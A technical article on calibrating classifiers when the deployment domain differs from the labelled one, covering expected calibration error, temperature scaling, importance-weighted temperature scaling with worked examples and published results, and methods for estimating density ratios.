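# Importance-weighted temperature scaling and other calibration methods for shifted domains

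## Calibration, temperature scaling and what a change of domain does to them

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or product reviews, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also attach a confidence to each prediction. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the predictions are right. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence, for instance when a hospital passes low-confidence scans to a doctor.

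Engineers can usually correct poor calibration with a modest set of labelled examples if these resemble the data on which the classifier will run, but often they don't. For example, a hospital may have labels for its own patients' scans but want to use the classifier at a second hospital that has no labels. The labelled data come from the source domain, and the unlabelled data on which the classifier will run come from the target domain. Importance-weighted temperature scaling fits a standard correction on the source examples but gives more weight to those that resemble target data. Other methods calibrate directly on the unlabelled target data or prepare for unseen target domains.

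### Measuring calibration

For an input $x$ and $K$ possible classes, a neural classifier computes $K$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_K$, called logits, with a larger logit for a more favoured class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every $c$ between 0 and 1, a fraction $c$ of its predictions with confidence $c$ are correct.

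No finite sample allows a direct check of this, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets round the difficulty by grouping predictions of similar confidence into bins. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Take 100 predictions in three bins. The first holds 50 predictions with average confidence 0.95, of which 43 are right, a gap of 0.09. The second holds 30 with average confidence 0.75, of which 21 are right, a gap of 0.05. The third holds 20 with average confidence 0.55, of which 12 are right; the gap is again 0.05, though here the classifier is underconfident. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3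 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07, or 7%.

Merging the second and third bins gives one bin of 50 predictions with average confidence 0.67 and accuracy 0.66, so the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the ECE drops to 5%. The classifier has not changed, but the two bins' opposite gaps have cancelled. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies such cancellation as one of two errors in binned estimates. The other is sampling noise, which pushes the estimate up. Using more bins makes this noise worse because each bin holds fewer predictions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier leaves a single prediction of confidence 0.8 in a bin, the bin's accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so the measured gap is 0.8 or 0.2 instead of the true value of zero. This is why the binned ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out.

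The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. Modern classifiers make most of their predictions with high confidence, so a few equal-width bins carry nearly all the weight. Adaptive ECE sets the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. In simulations fitted to image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that these equal-count bins gave consistently less biased estimates than equal-width ones, and that the best number of bins depends on the sample size.

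The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked the language model GPT-5.2 to give its confidence on multiple-choice questions as a number from 0 to 100. For the same set of answers, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. This is an extreme case, since the model used only a few round numbers. The ranking of the conditions they compared stayed the same at every bin count they tried, which is somewhat reassuring. It is safest to compare ECE values from the same study, computed with the same bins.

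Two other measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL, or log-loss) is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gave the true class. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.

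Neither measures calibration alone. A forecaster that ignores its input and gives each class its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate a classical decomposition, in which the expected Brier score equals the squared calibration error plus one minus sharpness. Sharpness is high when the forecasts separate inputs into groups with nearly certain outcomes. The useless forecaster has no calibration error, but its sharpness is low. ECE leaves out sharpness, which would be a serious flaw if a method could lower its ECE by making worse predictions. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, cannot do this because it doesn't change any predicted class.

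### Temperature scaling

That correction is temperature scaling. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the uncorrected model ($T = 1$) has a confidence of 0.84. The confidence falls to 0.63 at $T = 2$ and rises to 0.98 at $T = 0.5$. Very high temperatures push all classes towards equal probability, and temperatures near zero push the top class towards certainty. The top class stays the same because dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which one is largest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a prediction.

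To find $T$, one freezes the network and minimises the log-loss on labelled examples that were not used in training. A large network eventually classifies almost all of its training data correctly, and Guo and colleagues explain that it can then lower its training loss further by becoming more confident. Its inflated confidence would therefore appear justified if it were measured on the training data.

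The temperature is easy to fit because the loss is convex in $1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss has a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If the classifier gets every example right, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and confidence towards certainty, which is a real risk when the held-out set is small.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, which replaces $T$ with a full matrix of weights plus an offset for each class. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters. They fitted these on 5,000 images, and the ECE rose to 25.5%. Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it did worse because it overfitted.

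Temperature scaling needs little data because it fits a single parameter, which every labelled example helps to estimate. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), one image classifier on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 had an ECE after temperature scaling of 1.06% with 5,000 calibration examples and 2.44% with 250, so the error was 2.3 times as high with a twentieth of the data. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) also found low errors on larger image datasets when the temperature was fitted on as little as a tenth of the usual validation data.

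### When the domain changes

All of these results assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, validation and test examples come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, we have labelled examples $(x, y)$ from the source, whose inputs follow a distribution $p(x)$, and unlabelled inputs $x$ from the target, which follow a different distribution $q(x)$. The classifier is already trained and stays fixed. The task is to choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on the target.

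We can learn about target labels from source labels only if the two domains are linked in some way. Most of the methods assume covariate shift, where the inputs are distributed differently, $p(x) \neq q(x)$, but the label probabilities for a given input are the same, $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$. Two hospitals with different patient populations fit this description if patients with identical scans have the same chance of disease in both. Under label shift, the class frequencies differ, $p(y) \neq q(y)$, but each class looks the same in both domains, $p(x \mid y) = q(x \mid y)$, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same on a scan. Real changes of domain can mix the two. In the chest X-ray and retina tasks of *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the scanners or other equipment, the patients and the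 prevalence of disease all change at once.

The covariate shift assumption helps only where the domains overlap, meaning that every input found in the target can also occur in the source ($p(x) > 0$ wherever $q(x) > 0$). Park and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ has a finite upper bound, so that no kind of input is vastly more common in the target than in the source. Suppose a classifier's source domain is labelled photographs and its target domain is pencil sketches. The label probabilities for a given image may well be the same in both domains, but if no photograph looks like a sketch, the source has no labelled examples from which to estimate those probabilities for sketches.

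If the source temperature is applied unchanged to a target on which the classifier is less accurate, it is usually too low. Mattei and Loureiro's interpretation of the fit helps explain why. At the fitted $T$, the average log-loss on the source labels equals the average log-loss expected under the classifier's own probabilities. The temperature therefore reflects how often, and how badly, the classifier errs on the source, and doesn't account for its more frequent errors on the target. The classifier's confidence may also drop on unfamiliar inputs, but typically by less than its accuracy. Suppose accuracy and average confidence are both 90% on the source after fitting, but on the target accuracy is 70% and average confidence is 82%. The classifier is then overconfident by 12 points on average, its ECE is at least 12% whatever the bins, and only a higher temperature can close the gap. However,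 no theorem guarantees that confidence will fall by less than accuracy.

By the same reasoning, a temperature high enough for the target will tend to leave the classifier underconfident on the source. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image-classification tasks and found that, across many calibration methods, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original domain.

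Unsupervised domain adaptation raises a model's accuracy on the target domain but can worsen its calibration. It trains the model on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, usually by pushing the network to represent both domains alike. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) compared adapted models with one trained on the source alone, over the 12 transfer tasks of Office-Home, a set of images of 65 kinds of object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs). The adapted models were more accurate on the target but had a higher ECE. The same pattern appeared on Office-31, a smaller set of office objects, and on a transfer from photographs to sketches with 1,000 classes.

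The adapted networks were less well calibrated than the unadapted ones, but calibration error did not rise by a fixed amount with each point of accuracy gained. MDD, one of the more accurate adaptation methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, had an average ECE of 22.7% on six Office-Home tasks, while MCD, another adaptation method, had 28.4%. A plausible cause of the worse calibration is that a network trained to make target inputs look like source inputs becomes about as confident on both, although its accuracy on target inputs improves but remains lower. These networks date from 2020, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models are better calibrated than those trained from scratch, including on shifted data.

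### The recovered share

Raw ECE values make it hard to judge a calibration method across tasks, because the tasks differ in how much error there was to begin with and in how much of it any temperature could remove. A useful yardstick is the oracle: temperature scaling fitted with the target labels, which a real user does not have. The recovered share sets a method's gain against the oracle's, with all three errors measured on the target:

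$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{uncalibrated error} - \text{method's error}}{\text{uncalibrated error} - \text{oracle error}}$$

A share of 1 (100%) matches the oracle, and a share between 0 and 1 is the fraction of the removable error that the method removed. A share of 0 means the method did not change the error, and a negative share means it increased the error. Values above 1 are possible because the oracle minimises log-loss and need not have the lowest attainable ECE. The share becomes unstable when the oracle removes little error. If only two points of error are removable, half a point of noise in the method's error moves the share by 25 percentage points.

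Wang and colleagues' results are enough to do the calculation for source temperature scaling, which applies the source temperature unchanged to the target. The review tasks use Amazon product reviews, with one product category as the source and another as the target.

| Model or data, and task | ECE before (%) | Source scaling (%) | Oracle (%) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDD, Office-Home, average of six tasks | 22.7 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 31% |
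| MCD, Office-Home, average of six tasks | 28.4 | 18.5 | 5.7 | 44% |
| MDD, simulated to real images (VisDA) | 30.5 | 29.1 | 7.4 | 6% |
| Reviews, DVDs to books | 20.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 96% |
| Reviews, kitchen appliances to DVDs | 14.5 | 14.9 | 2.0 | −3% |
| Reviews, electronics to books | 11.3 | 17.1 | 2.6 | −67% |

On images, then, source scaling helps but leaves more than half of the removable error. Even a single temperature fitted with the target labels (the oracle column) leaves an error of about 6% on Office-Home, and no other $T$ is likely to do much better.

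Over all 12 review tasks, the average errors give a share of 52%, but the share is negative for four tasks, all of which go from household goods (electronics or kitchen appliances) to media (books or DVDs). In the opposite direction, source scaling recovered between 57% and 92%. Both directions involve the same two groups of products, so the distance between the domains cannot be the whole explanation. A check on held-out source data would not reveal the danger, because source scaling is designed to make the classifier look well calibrated on source data.

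## Fitting the temperature on reweighted source data

Temperature scaling fitted on source data gives too little weight to inputs that are rare in the source but common in the target. Importance-weighted temperature scaling corrects this by multiplying the loss of each source example by the target-to-source density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, so an input that is three times as common in the target as in the source counts three times. Statisticians had long used this weighting for other purposes, and Pampari and Ermon (2020) applied it to temperature scaling in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*.

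### Why the weighted loss equals the target loss

Let $\ell_T(x,y) = -\log p_y(T)$ be the log-loss of one example at temperature $T$. We want the $T$ with the lowest average loss on the target:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell_T(x,y)] &= \int q(x)\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\ell_T(x,y)\,dx && (1)\\
&= \int q(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell_T(x,y)\,dx && (2)\\
&= \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell_T(x,y)\,dx && (3)\\
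&= \mathbb{E}_{p}[w(x)\,\ell_T(x,y)] && (4)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 is the average written out in full. Line 2 uses the covariate shift assumption to replace the unknown $q(y \mid x)$ with $p(y \mid x)$. Line 3 multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which requires overlap. Line 4 is an average over source examples, for which we have labels. The two losses are equal at every temperature, so the same $T$ minimises both.

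*Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) also states that this identity requires overlap. Without overlap, line 3 covers only the inputs that the source can produce. If 30% of target inputs lie outside that region, the weighted loss omits them, and the fitted temperature depends only on the other 70%. The omission would be visible in exact weights, which would average 0.7 over the source instead of 1. However, people usually rescale estimated weights to average 1, which hides it.

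If the covariate shift assumption fails, the weighted loss estimates the loss on an imaginary target that has the real target's inputs but the source's label probabilities. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that some assumption about the target's labels is unavoidable. For example, two possible targets could each consist of a single repeated input, with the positive label having probability 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. Their unlabelled data are identical, so any method without target labels must give the same probability for both, and that probability will be off by at least 1/4 for one of them.

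The identity holds for any loss that is an average over examples, such as the squared error that Park and colleagues weight. ECE is not such an average, because it takes the absolute value of a gap within each bin. Minimising the weighted log-loss therefore does not necessarily give the lowest ECE, even with perfect weights.

### The algorithm and a worked example

The method needs a trained classifier, labelled source examples held out from its training, and unlabelled target inputs.

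1. Run the classifier on the $n$ held-out source examples and keep the logits $z_i$ and labels $y_i$.
2. Estimate the weight $w_i$ of each of these examples, usually with a domain classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs.
3. Find the $T > 0$ that minimises the weighted negative log-likelihood

$$\hat{L}(T) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl[-\log \operatorname{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}\bigr]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

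4. Divide the logits of every target input by this $T$ before the softmax.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter in step 3, since doubling all of them does not move the minimum. The loss is still convex in $1/T$ because the weights are never negative, so the fit is as easy as before. Step 4 applies the same temperature to every target input and does not use the weights. For a new target domain, one repeats the procedure from step 2 without retraining the network.

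Suppose a binary classifier favours its predicted class by a logit margin of 4 on every input, which gives a confidence of 0.982. In both domains it is right on 95% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones. Easy inputs make up 90% of the source but only 40% of the target. The weights are therefore 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 for easy inputs and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for hard ones. With 1,000 labelled source examples, the expected counts are:

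| Inputs | Right | Wrong | Weight | Right, weighted | Wrong, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (900) | 855 | 45 | 0.444 | 380 | 20 |
| Hard (100) | 60 | 40 | 6 | 360 | 240 |
| All (1,000) | 915 | 85 | | 740 | 260 |

The weighted counts are exactly what 1,000 labelled target examples would give on average. At temperature $T$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-4/T})$ on every input, and the log-loss is lowest when this equals the accuracy $a$. Solving for the temperature gives

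$$T = \frac{4}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

The unweighted source accuracy of 0.915 gives $T$ ≈ 1.68. The weighted accuracy of 0.74 gives $T$ ≈ 3.82, the same temperature that target labels would have given. The target ECE is 24.2% before calibration. The source temperature lowers it to 17.5%, a 28% reduction, and the weighted temperature lowers it to zero. The target log-loss is 1.06 before calibration, 0.71 with the source temperature and 0.57 with the weighted one.

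The new temperature suits only the target's mix of inputs. On the source, the classifier is now underconfident by 17.5 points. Even on the target, its confidence of 0.74 is too low for the easy inputs and too high for the hard ones. ECE does not measure these errors because all the predictions have the same confidence, and no temperature could fix them because all the logits are the same. The result also depends on the covariate shift assumption. If the classifier were right on only half of the target's hard inputs, its target accuracy would be 0.68, but the weighted fit would still give a confidence of 0.74. Nobody could detect the difference without target labels.

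### When the weights change the answer

The idea goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), a study of settings such as sample surveys, where the sample differs from the population of interest. Shimodaira proved that with a large sample, the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, and equal weights are best otherwise.

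When the margin is 4 on every input, no single temperature can give 0.95 for easy inputs and 0.60 for hard ones, so the model is misspecified and the weights matter. If the margins were instead 5.89 on easy inputs and 0.81 on hard ones, a temperature of 2 would give the right confidence for both. The source fit and the weighted fit would then both approach 2 as the data grew, and weighting would only add noise.

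Afrin and Shihab tested this contrast with data simulated from the scores of language models that grade other models' answers. Their calibrator was Platt scaling, a two-parameter method that could fit only a rising relation between score and accuracy. In one test, they set the true accuracy to 0.75 for scores below the median and 0.25 for scores above it, and gave the source mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. The mean squared error of the probabilities on the target was 0.324 without weights and 0.257 with exact weights, while a constant probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. In a milder test that used the graders' own relation between score and accuracy, the error was 0.232 without weights and 0.234 with them, so weighting did not help. Weighting finds the best fit to the target that the calibrator allows, which can still be a poor fit.

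A flexible enough calibrator makes weights unnecessary in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, where accuracy depends only on the score. Weights are still needed in the easy/hard example, because inputs with the same score differ in accuracy and their mix changes. Any calibrator that uses only the score, however flexible, will learn 0.915 from the unweighted source.

Temperature scaling chooses $T$ by its loss on held-out data, much as cross-validation chooses a model's tuning parameters. Weighted temperature scaling is therefore closely related to importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) introduced in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. They multiplied each validation error by the density ratio and proved that, when the ratios are known, the leave-one-out version gives an unbiased estimate of the target error of a model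 trained on one fewer example. The proof holds for any loss and any training method.

In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve and tested them on inputs further to the right. A tuning parameter set how strongly the density ratio counted in the fit. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 when they chose this parameter by weighted cross-validation and 0.356 when they used ordinary cross-validation. They report very similar results when they estimated the densities from data, but this problem had a single input variable, and densities are much harder to estimate for images.

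### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The same weights work with other calibrators, because only the function being fitted changes. Binary Platt scaling turns a classifier's score $f$ into the probability $1/(1+\exp(Af+B))$. Like temperature scaling, it fits its parameters, $A$ and $B$, by minimising the log-loss, so the weighted version multiplies each example's loss by $w_i$. The offset $B$ lets it correct a classifier that is biased towards one class, which temperature scaling cannot do.

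Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It chooses fitted values $\hat{y}_i$ that minimise $\sum_i w_i(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2$ under that constraint, so the importance weights can be used directly as $w_i$. Because it assumes so little, it is prone to overfitting. *Probability calibration*, a page in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, recommends it only with more than about 1,000 examples. Uneven weights raise that requirement, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the fit.

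All three calibrators are available in scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV*, which added temperature scaling in version 1.8. Its fitting function accepts a weight for each example, but users must supply these weights themselves. Users can also freeze a trained classifier so that the fit affects only the calibrator.

A simpler calibrator comes with a guarantee that temperature scaling lacks. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) divides the scores into $B$ bins and uses the weighted fraction of positive labels in each bin, $\sum_i w_i y_i / \sum_i w_i$, as the calibrated probability. If the exact weights are known and lie between two positive bounds $L$ and $U$, the error in every bin is, with high probability, at most a constant times

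$$\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^2\sqrt{\frac{B\ln(6B/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the bound fails. In the easy/hard example, $U/L$ is 6/0.444 = 13.5, so the bound is about 180 times as loose as with equal weights. This is a worst case, and the typical error is much smaller. The same paper proves that no calibrator that maps different scores to different probabilities, as temperature and Platt scaling do, can have a comparable guarantee for every distribution, even when the domain doesn't change.

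### Results on real images

Pampari and Ermon tested weighted temperature and Platt scaling on 20 transfer tasks from three image collections. For Office-31, which contains Amazon product pictures, webcam images and digital camera images of 31 kinds of object, they trained a 50-layer network on the source alone. For Office-Home and the handwritten digit sets MNIST and USPS, they used CDAN, an unsupervised domain adaptation method. Where no standard split existed, they trained on 70% of the source and calibrated on the rest. They measured ECE on 70% of the target and fitted the oracle on the other 30%.

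They estimated the weights with a small neural network that distinguished source from target inputs using the classifier's internal features instead of raw pixels. The two domains overlap more in features than in pixels, but line 2 of the derivation then requires the label probabilities given the features to be the same in both domains. This can fail even when covariate shift holds for the images. If the features in the easy/hard example did not distinguish easy from hard inputs, every weight would be 1, and the method would return the source temperature of 1.68.

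The ECE values for temperature scaling, averaged over tasks where there are several, were:

| Data | ECE before (%) | Source (%) | Weighted (%) | Oracle (%) | Recovered share, source | Recovered share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, six tasks | 8.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 30% | 49% |
| Office-Home, 12 tasks | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 10% | 8% |
| USPS to MNIST | 30.9 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 14.0 | 92% | 119% |
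| MNIST to USPS | 20.6 | 19.6 | 13.0 | 4.2 | 6% | 46% |

Weighting clearly helped on the digits. On Office-31, one task accounts for the whole gain. On that task, from webcam to Amazon pictures, source scaling raised the ECE from 4.5% to 13.6%, and weighting brought it down to 3.9%. Over the other five tasks, the average ECE was 5.6% with source scaling and 6.3% with weighting. On Office-Home, weighting beat source scaling on six tasks and lost on six, and both left about nine tenths of the removable error in place. Over all 20 tasks, weighting beat source scaling on 11, barely more than the 10 expected by chance.

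Weighting helped Platt scaling much more reliably, lowering the ECE on 18 of the 20 tasks and tying on one. The average ECE fell from 13.4% to 8.8% on Office-Home and from 13.3% to 6.9% on Office-31. But unweighted Platt scaling was a weak baseline, since it was worse than no calibration on both collections. Pampari and Ermon's multi-class version feeds all the class outputs into a logistic regression, which has 4,290 parameters for 65 classes. It probably overfitted, as matrix scaling did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. It can also change the predicted classes, so its ECE may describe a classifier with a different accuracy.

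Pampari and Ermon highlight three improvements that make the method look stronger than their full results do. They report that the ECE fell from 14.7% to 6% (digital camera to Amazon), from 20.6% to 7.7% (MNIST to USPS) and from 13.3% to 6.4% (clip art to product pictures). All three comparisons are with the uncalibrated model, and the first two results come from weighted Platt scaling. Weighted temperature scaling reduced the ECE to only 13.4% and 13.0% on those two tasks. On the third task, scaling on unweighted source data had already reduced it to 7.9%, so the weights contributed 1.5 points.

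Pampari and Ermon attribute the weak results mainly to poor weights. Two of the Office-31 domains are small, so the network that distinguishes source from target can overfit and assign extreme weights. The few validation images may also have made the calibrators unreliable. Weighted scaling came close to the oracle in their tests with known weights.

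## Estimating the density ratio

Outside simulations, the density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ is unknown, so users of weighted temperature scaling have to estimate it from two sets of inputs, one from each domain. Estimating $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ separately and then dividing works for one or two input variables but fails for images, text and most feature vectors.

Kernel density estimation, a standard method, estimates the density at a point from how many examples lie close to it, but in high dimensions hardly any examples do. In 64 dimensions, a cube half as wide as the data's range in every direction covers only one part in $2^{64}$ of the space. The density estimates are therefore poor, and division magnifies their errors wherever the estimate of $p(x)$ is near zero. Errors also multiply across dimensions. If 64 features are independent and the estimated ratio for each is 10% too high, the product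 is about 446 times the true ratio.

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, compared several kinds of weights on five datasets of molecules. The target in each was the 15% of molecules furthest from the dataset's centre. Instead of ECE, they measured coverage: they used the weighted source examples to build sets of classes that should contain the true class with a chosen probability, and recorded how far the actual frequency was from that probability. Averaged over the five datasets, the gaps were:

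| Weights | Average coverage gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Two densities divided, 64 features | 0.242 |
| Two densities divided, 8 features | 0.140 |
| Domain classifier, 64 features | 0.178 |
| Kernel mean matching, 64 features | 0.113 |

With 64 features, estimating the two densities and dividing them worked no better than using no weights. The last two methods in the table estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

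### The domain classifier

Suppose a domain classifier trains on $n_{\text{source}}$ inputs from the source and $n_{\text{target}}$ from the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input $x$ from this pool belongs to the target are

$$\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)} = \frac{n_{\text{target}}\,q(x)}{n_{\text{source}}\,p(x)}$$

and rearranging gives the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{source}}}{n_{\text{target}}}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

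Suppose the easy/hard example has 1,000 source inputs (900 easy, 100 hard) and 500 target inputs (200 easy, 300 hard). A hard input comes from the target with probability 300/400 = 0.75, so the odds are 3. Multiplying the odds by 1,000/500 = 2, the ratio of source to target sample sizes, gives a weight of 6. For an easy input, the probability is 200/1,100, the odds are 0.222 and the weight is 0.444. This calculation gives the exact weights without using either density.

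Real domain classifiers only approximate these probabilities, and three precautions make a large difference.

If one domain supplies most of the inputs, a classifier can do well by nearly always guessing that domain, so it helps to balance the samples. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws each training input from the source or the target with equal probability, which makes the factor $n_{\text{source}}/n_{\text{target}}$ equal to 1. Omitting this factor when the samples are unbalanced doesn't harm temperature scaling, where only relative weights matter, but it would distort the effect of any upper limit on the weights.

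**Held-out data.** A flexible domain classifier can memorise its training inputs and give the source examples among them a target probability near zero, and therefore almost no weight. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) avoids this by splitting the data into folds and weighting each fold with a classifier trained on the others. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) keeps the calibration examples out of the weight estimation entirely. A similar problem can arise when the features come from a network that was trained on some of the source images. Its features for those images may be unusual, and the domain classifier may learn to recognise the network's training images instead of the source domain.

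**The domain classifier should be calibrated, because small errors in outputs near 1 cause large errors in the weights.** With balanced samples, outputs of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give weights of 9, 99 and 999. The change from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the weight by about ten. If the other 999 source examples all have weight 1, an example with weight 99 supplies 9% of the total weight, and one with weight 999 supplies half. Training does little to prevent such errors, because moving the output from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the log-loss on a target input only from 0.010 to 0.001.

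This calibration problem is easier than the original one because the domain labels are always available. Ordinary temperature scaling on held-out inputs from both domains is enough. With balanced samples, dividing the domain classifier's logit by $T$ raises every weight to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 2 reduces a weight of 999 to about 32. But no method can check extreme outputs well, because among 1,000 inputs with a true target probability of 0.999, only about one comes from the source.

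Laghuvarapu and colleagues' results show that these weights can be erratic. Using logistic regression as the domain classifier lowered the coverage gap from 0.409 to 0.073 on Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, but raised it from 0.185 to 0.297 on a set of compounds tested against HIV.

### Kernel mean matching and least squares

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights of the source examples directly. If the molecules have an average mass of 300 units in the source and 350 in the target, good weights should raise the weighted source average to 350. The method makes such averages agree for a large family of functions at once. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity between two inputs, defines this family through a feature map $\varphi$. With $n$ source inputs $x_i$ and $m$ target inputs $x'_j$, the weights solve

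$$\min_{w}\ \Bigl\|\frac1m\sum_{j}\varphi(x'_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i}w_i\,\varphi(x_i)\Bigr\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le w_i\le B$$

and an average weight close to 1. The limit $B$ is the main attraction, because no example can receive a weight of 999 if $B$ is 30, the value Laghuvarapu and colleagues used. The method therefore suits small or poorly overlapping samples on which a domain classifier gives extreme weights. Its drawbacks are that the result depends on the kernel, that the limit biases the weights whenever the true ratio exceeds it, and that new source examples require a new fit.

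Kernel mean matching had a smaller gap than the domain classifier on four of the five molecule datasets. Laghuvarapu and colleagues also tried a selective version, which excludes target molecules that have no good match in the source data. Its average gap was only 0.063, but this figure is not comparable with the others because the selective version kept just half of the target molecules, presumably the easier half.

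Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) instead fitted a function $r(x)$ to the ratio by least squares. The true ratio is unknown, but the squared error expands into terms that do not require it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(r(x)-w(x))^2\bigr]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)^2]-\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)]+\text{constant}$$

The middle term appears because weighting a source average by $w(x)$ turns it into a target average. Source inputs are enough to estimate the first term on the right, and target inputs the second. If $r$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, $r(x)=\sum_j\theta_j\phi_j(x)$, the solution is

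$$\theta = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}h$$

where $H$ holds the source averages of the products $\phi_j\phi_k$, $h$ holds the target averages of the $\phi_j$, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that steadies the fit. In the easy/hard example, let one function indicate easy inputs and the other hard ones. Then $H$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and $h$ is (0.4, 0.6). Without a penalty the weights are 0.444 and 6, as they should be. With $\lambda = 0.1$ they become 0.4 and 3. The penalty halves the weight of the inputs that are rare in the source and hardly changes the other.

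The problem is quadratic and has a closed-form solution (*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, 2026), so it is quick to compare many penalties and kernels. The fitted function also gives weights for new examples. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) uses a kernel version to avoid the instability of classifier-based weights.

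### Very large and unbounded ratios

When two domains are far apart, a domain classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give a very poor estimate of the density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They found that it typically appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio, exceeds about 20. A divergence of 20 corresponds to a typical ratio of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

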